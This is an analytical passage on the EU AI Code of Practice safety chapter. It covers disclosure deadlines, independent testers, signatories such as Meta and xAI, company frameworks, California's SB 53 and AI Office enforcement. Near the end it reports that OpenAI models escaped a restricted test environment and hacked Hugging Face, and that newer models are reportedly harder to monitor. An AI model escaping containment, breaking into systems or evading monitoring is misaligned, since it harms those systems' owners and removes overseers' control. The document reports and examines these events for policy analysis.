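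The AI Office could settle the matter without amending the Code because, under the recitals, the chapter's interpretation depends on any guidance the Office gives on the Act. When the Code came out, the chairs asked for continuing guidance on compliance. The Commission's questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, don't explain the word. It could also be clarified in the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and signatories discuss how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the taskforce's meeting on 17 July covered monitoring models after release, managing systemic risk, and copyright.

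### The deadlines in practice

Suppose a company notifies the Commission on Monday 3 May 2027 that it has a model with systemic risk, and places the model on the EU market on Thursday 10 June. Ignoring public holidays, the dates are as follows.

The company must confirm its Framework by 27 May, two weeks before release, because that date comes before the other deadline of 31 May, four weeks after the notification. If it confirms the Framework on 27 May, the AI Office must have access to it by 3 June, a week before the launch. The Model Report is due on 10 June, or by 1 July if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report. If the model is among the company's most capable and none of the exceptions applies, an updated report is due by about 10 December. The first yearly assessment of the Framework is due by 10 June 2028.

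The public summaries have no deadline, because the drafters dropped the ones in the second draft. A company could publish a summary in 2028 without being late, although a summary published after a newer model has replaced the old one would hardly help anyone assess the risk.

| Document | Recipient | Deadline | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and updates | AI Office | Five business days after confirmation | None |
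| Model Report | AI Office | Release on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Only what national security law requires |
| Updated Model Report | AI Office | Five business days after confirmation | Only what national security law requires |
| Further technical documents and records | AI Office, on request | None in the chapter | None specified |
| Summary of the Framework, if necessary and not exempt | Public | None | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
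| Summary of the Model Report, if necessary and not exempt | Public | None | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |

### What outside testers can publish

The public may also learn something from independent testers. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of them free access to a model after release. The testers get access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards, as well as, where available, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting these testers.

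Testers who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data, can publish what they find even if the company doesn't consider publication "necessary". The company may not retaliate against them, and it can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

This is a limited gain for the public. Companies choose the testers and don't have to provide this access for a risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer. The measure also gives testers access to the model but not to the company's Framework. Testers can report that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but unless the company has published its risk tiers, they can't tell whether that crosses a limit the company set for itself.

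## Who signed, who refused and what companies have published since

Most large Western AI developers have signed the Code. Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer has signed. The leading signatories publish safety frameworks, but most began doing so before the Code existed, and a California law now requires publication more firmly than the Code does.

### The signatories

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight companies had left the list, none of them a major developer, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined it. The Commission gives no reason for the departures on its page. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all remained.

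According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk can still sign the safety chapter if it specifies which of its models it will apply the chapter to. The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under the systemic-risk rules, so the chapter probably has little practical effect on many of the 21 signatories.

TechInformed noted that the first list contained no Chinese companies. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were still missing in September 2026, as were Apple and Nvidia. The Act still covers any models these companies place on the EU market, but they are not bound by the Code's duty to publish.

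### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that it created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission to "stop the clock". That letter was about the Act's timetable, and Mistral AI, one of the companies behind it, later signed the Code.

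Kaplan's claim that the code contains measures going "far beyond" the Act is hard to test because his statement doesn't name any. The Act doesn't require companies to publish safety summaries or give independent testers free access, so the claim holds for those measures. But most of the safety chapter only adds detail to duties already in Article 55, as codes of practice are meant to do, so "far beyond" seems an exaggeration, at least for this chapter. If Meta's main objection was to the copyright or transparency chapter, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later.

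Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. It was not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, and there is no public sign that it has changed its mind.

Meta still publishes a safety framework. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which followed from its promise at Seoul, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It has no section on manipulation or loss of control, two risks that signatories of the Code must address. In April 2026, Meta introduced a further framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, alongside its model Muse Spark.

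### xAI's partial signature

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code* quotes the statement at more length. xAI declared its support for AI safety but called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach".

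This objection is partly to the Act itself, which still binds xAI. The European Commission therefore notes on its list that the company must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter contains Measure 10.2, so xAI has the same conditional duty to publish safety documents as Google or OpenAI.

In August 2025, three weeks after the announcement, xAI replaced an earlier draft with a finished Risk Management Framework. Some of its limits are unusually specific, such as a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives to neutral questions. That limit is lax, but outsiders can criticise it only because xAI published the number. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, though the Commission still listed xAI under its own name in September.

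### What companies published before the Code

All eight developers in the table below signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and seven had published at least a draft framework before the Code came out in July 2025.

| Company | Signature, September 2026 | First public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole Code | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Whole Code | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 |
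| Google | Whole Code | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 |
| Microsoft | Whole Code | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 |
| Amazon | Whole Code | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 |
| Mistral AI | Whole Code | None by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Risk Management Framework, draft of February 2025 |
| Meta | None | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 |

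The companies wrote these first versions as standalone policies, not as summaries of a longer document for a regulator. The Code therefore did not start the practice of publishing frameworks, although it may have influenced later versions. Google's third version, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a risk, two months after the Code made covering it compulsory for signatories. The timing suggests some influence, but Google may have had its own reasons.

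The chapter also asked for relatively little that was new to the industry as a whole. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, including Campos, 2025) compares companies' existing practices with the chapter's measures. A version from April 2025, which used the third draft, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the measures. Any one company may not have done everything in the chapter, though, and a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it resembles. The study was also done before the duties applied, so it can't show whether signatories have kept their commitments.

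### OpenAI's public summary

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest example of a document written for the Code. OpenAI describes it as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, almost ten months after the duties began to apply, and in the announcement called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents overlap, and OpenAI reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond what the law requires.

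The summary is more informative than the Code requires. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the third tier for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Outsiders can use definitions like these and OpenAI's published test results to argue that the company has put a model in the wrong tier.

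OpenAI also commits not to release a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. When it can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it says it has treated the model as if it had. But it makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, which leaves it a good deal of freedom.

The relevant sections leave out some of the information most useful to outsiders. The tier descriptions omit which tier OpenAI's current models have reached and when the company expects to reach the next one, and the safeguards section doesn't assign particular safeguards to each tier. The AI Office should have the forecasts and the safeguards for each tier, since both belong in the full Framework.

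OpenAI's summary gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them in the full Framework. OpenAI calls its work on this risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model over time. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI sent the AI Office tiers that it left out of the summary or hasn't written any.

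OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentions the system cards the company publishes with major releases as part of the work that supports the Code, but doesn't describe them as summaries of its Model Reports. A detailed system card could well contain everything that Measure 10.2 requires of such a summary. But if a company doesn't label it as one, outsiders can't tell whether the company considers itself bound to publish the information or is doing so by choice.

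### California's stricter duty

OpenAI's document also serves as the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53's main publication duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish their framework on their website, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it.

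Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

For the companies it covers, SB 53 is stricter than Measure 10.2 in almost every respect that matters to the public. It requires companies to publish the framework itself, while the Code accepts a summary. It also sets deadlines, has no exemption for similarly safe models, and doesn't let a company decide that publication is unnecessary. OpenAI's published text counts as a summary under the Code and as the framework itself under SB 53.

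Much of the text follows California's SB 53. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if, among other things, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which is close to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Its definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which also comes from SB 53. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, which again suggests that the law was the more immediate reason to publish.

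By contrast, OpenAI probably included the section on manipulation because of the Code. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, and in April 2025 OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. A year later it addressed the subject again in a public document, though in little detail. The Code may also have encouraged OpenAI to set out its risks in tiers, which SB 53 allows but doesn't require.

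So the EU can take some credit for what these documents contain, but little for the fact that large developers publish them. The EU's disclosure duty could matter more for companies that SB 53 doesn't reach because their annual revenue is below $500 million or their models fall between the two compute thresholds. It would also matter more if California repealed its law or Congress overrode it.

A company can satisfy both the Code and SB 53 with largely the same work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has published an example framework that draws on both. This overlap will make it even harder to tell which of them led a company to include a given passage in its framework.

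### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining them, when it sent out letters titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents some providers, reports that providers with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

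Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of these requests were probably not about severe risks, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the figure of more than 30 for questions about copyright, which apply to a much larger group of providers.

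Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she didn't name them. Others had received none, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. The Commission may therefore still have questions about a company that got no letter.

The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen did not mention the publication of Framework or Model Report summaries, but the Commission did contact developers that had failed to publish the required summary of their training data. The difference is understandable because the Act itself requires the training summary but not the safety summaries.

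If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

### Incidents and enforcement

The requests followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the case is hard to pursue because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

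The Commission asked about it anyway. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers are not public, so outsiders can't compare them with the companies' published frameworks.

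As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against any provider of general-purpose models or fined one. Four months is a short time to do so, but the pace has drawn criticism. Axel Voss, one of the members of Parliament who protested about the Code in July 2025, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

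That would take staff, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises, while the Code's chairs had wanted 100. The Office has at least opened other sources of information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool and channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on general-purpose models. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable, because the public would have trouble telling from a summary that a company is departing from its Framework. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

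### Guidance and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also influences frameworks through discussions with signatories. At the Signatory Taskforce's meeting in July 2026, the Office told signatories to use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses let a company loosen its own rules if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has contained one since April 2025.

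The warning is sensible, because a promise to stop at a certain level of risk means little if any rival's release can cancel it. Publication helps here, since anyone can look up OpenAI's clause and check whether the company changes it. If a company puts such a clause only in the full Framework, the public won't know it exists.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, gives more detailed guidance on Commitment 8. Under this commitment, a company must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works, and must describe this division of responsibilities in its Framework. The report sets priorities for companies and includes a detailed checklist.

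There seems to be no comparable report on Measure 10.2. The method used for Commitment 8 would help there, because it considers a provision's purpose and the EU principle of *effet utile*, which favours interpretations that give a rule practical effect. Applied to the duty to publish, that principle would count against a company that never finds publication "necessary".

The Commission could also change the wording of Measure 10.2. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of codes where appropriate. But in September 2026 the Commission was still offering the Code as published in July 2025, and no revision of the measure appears to be public.
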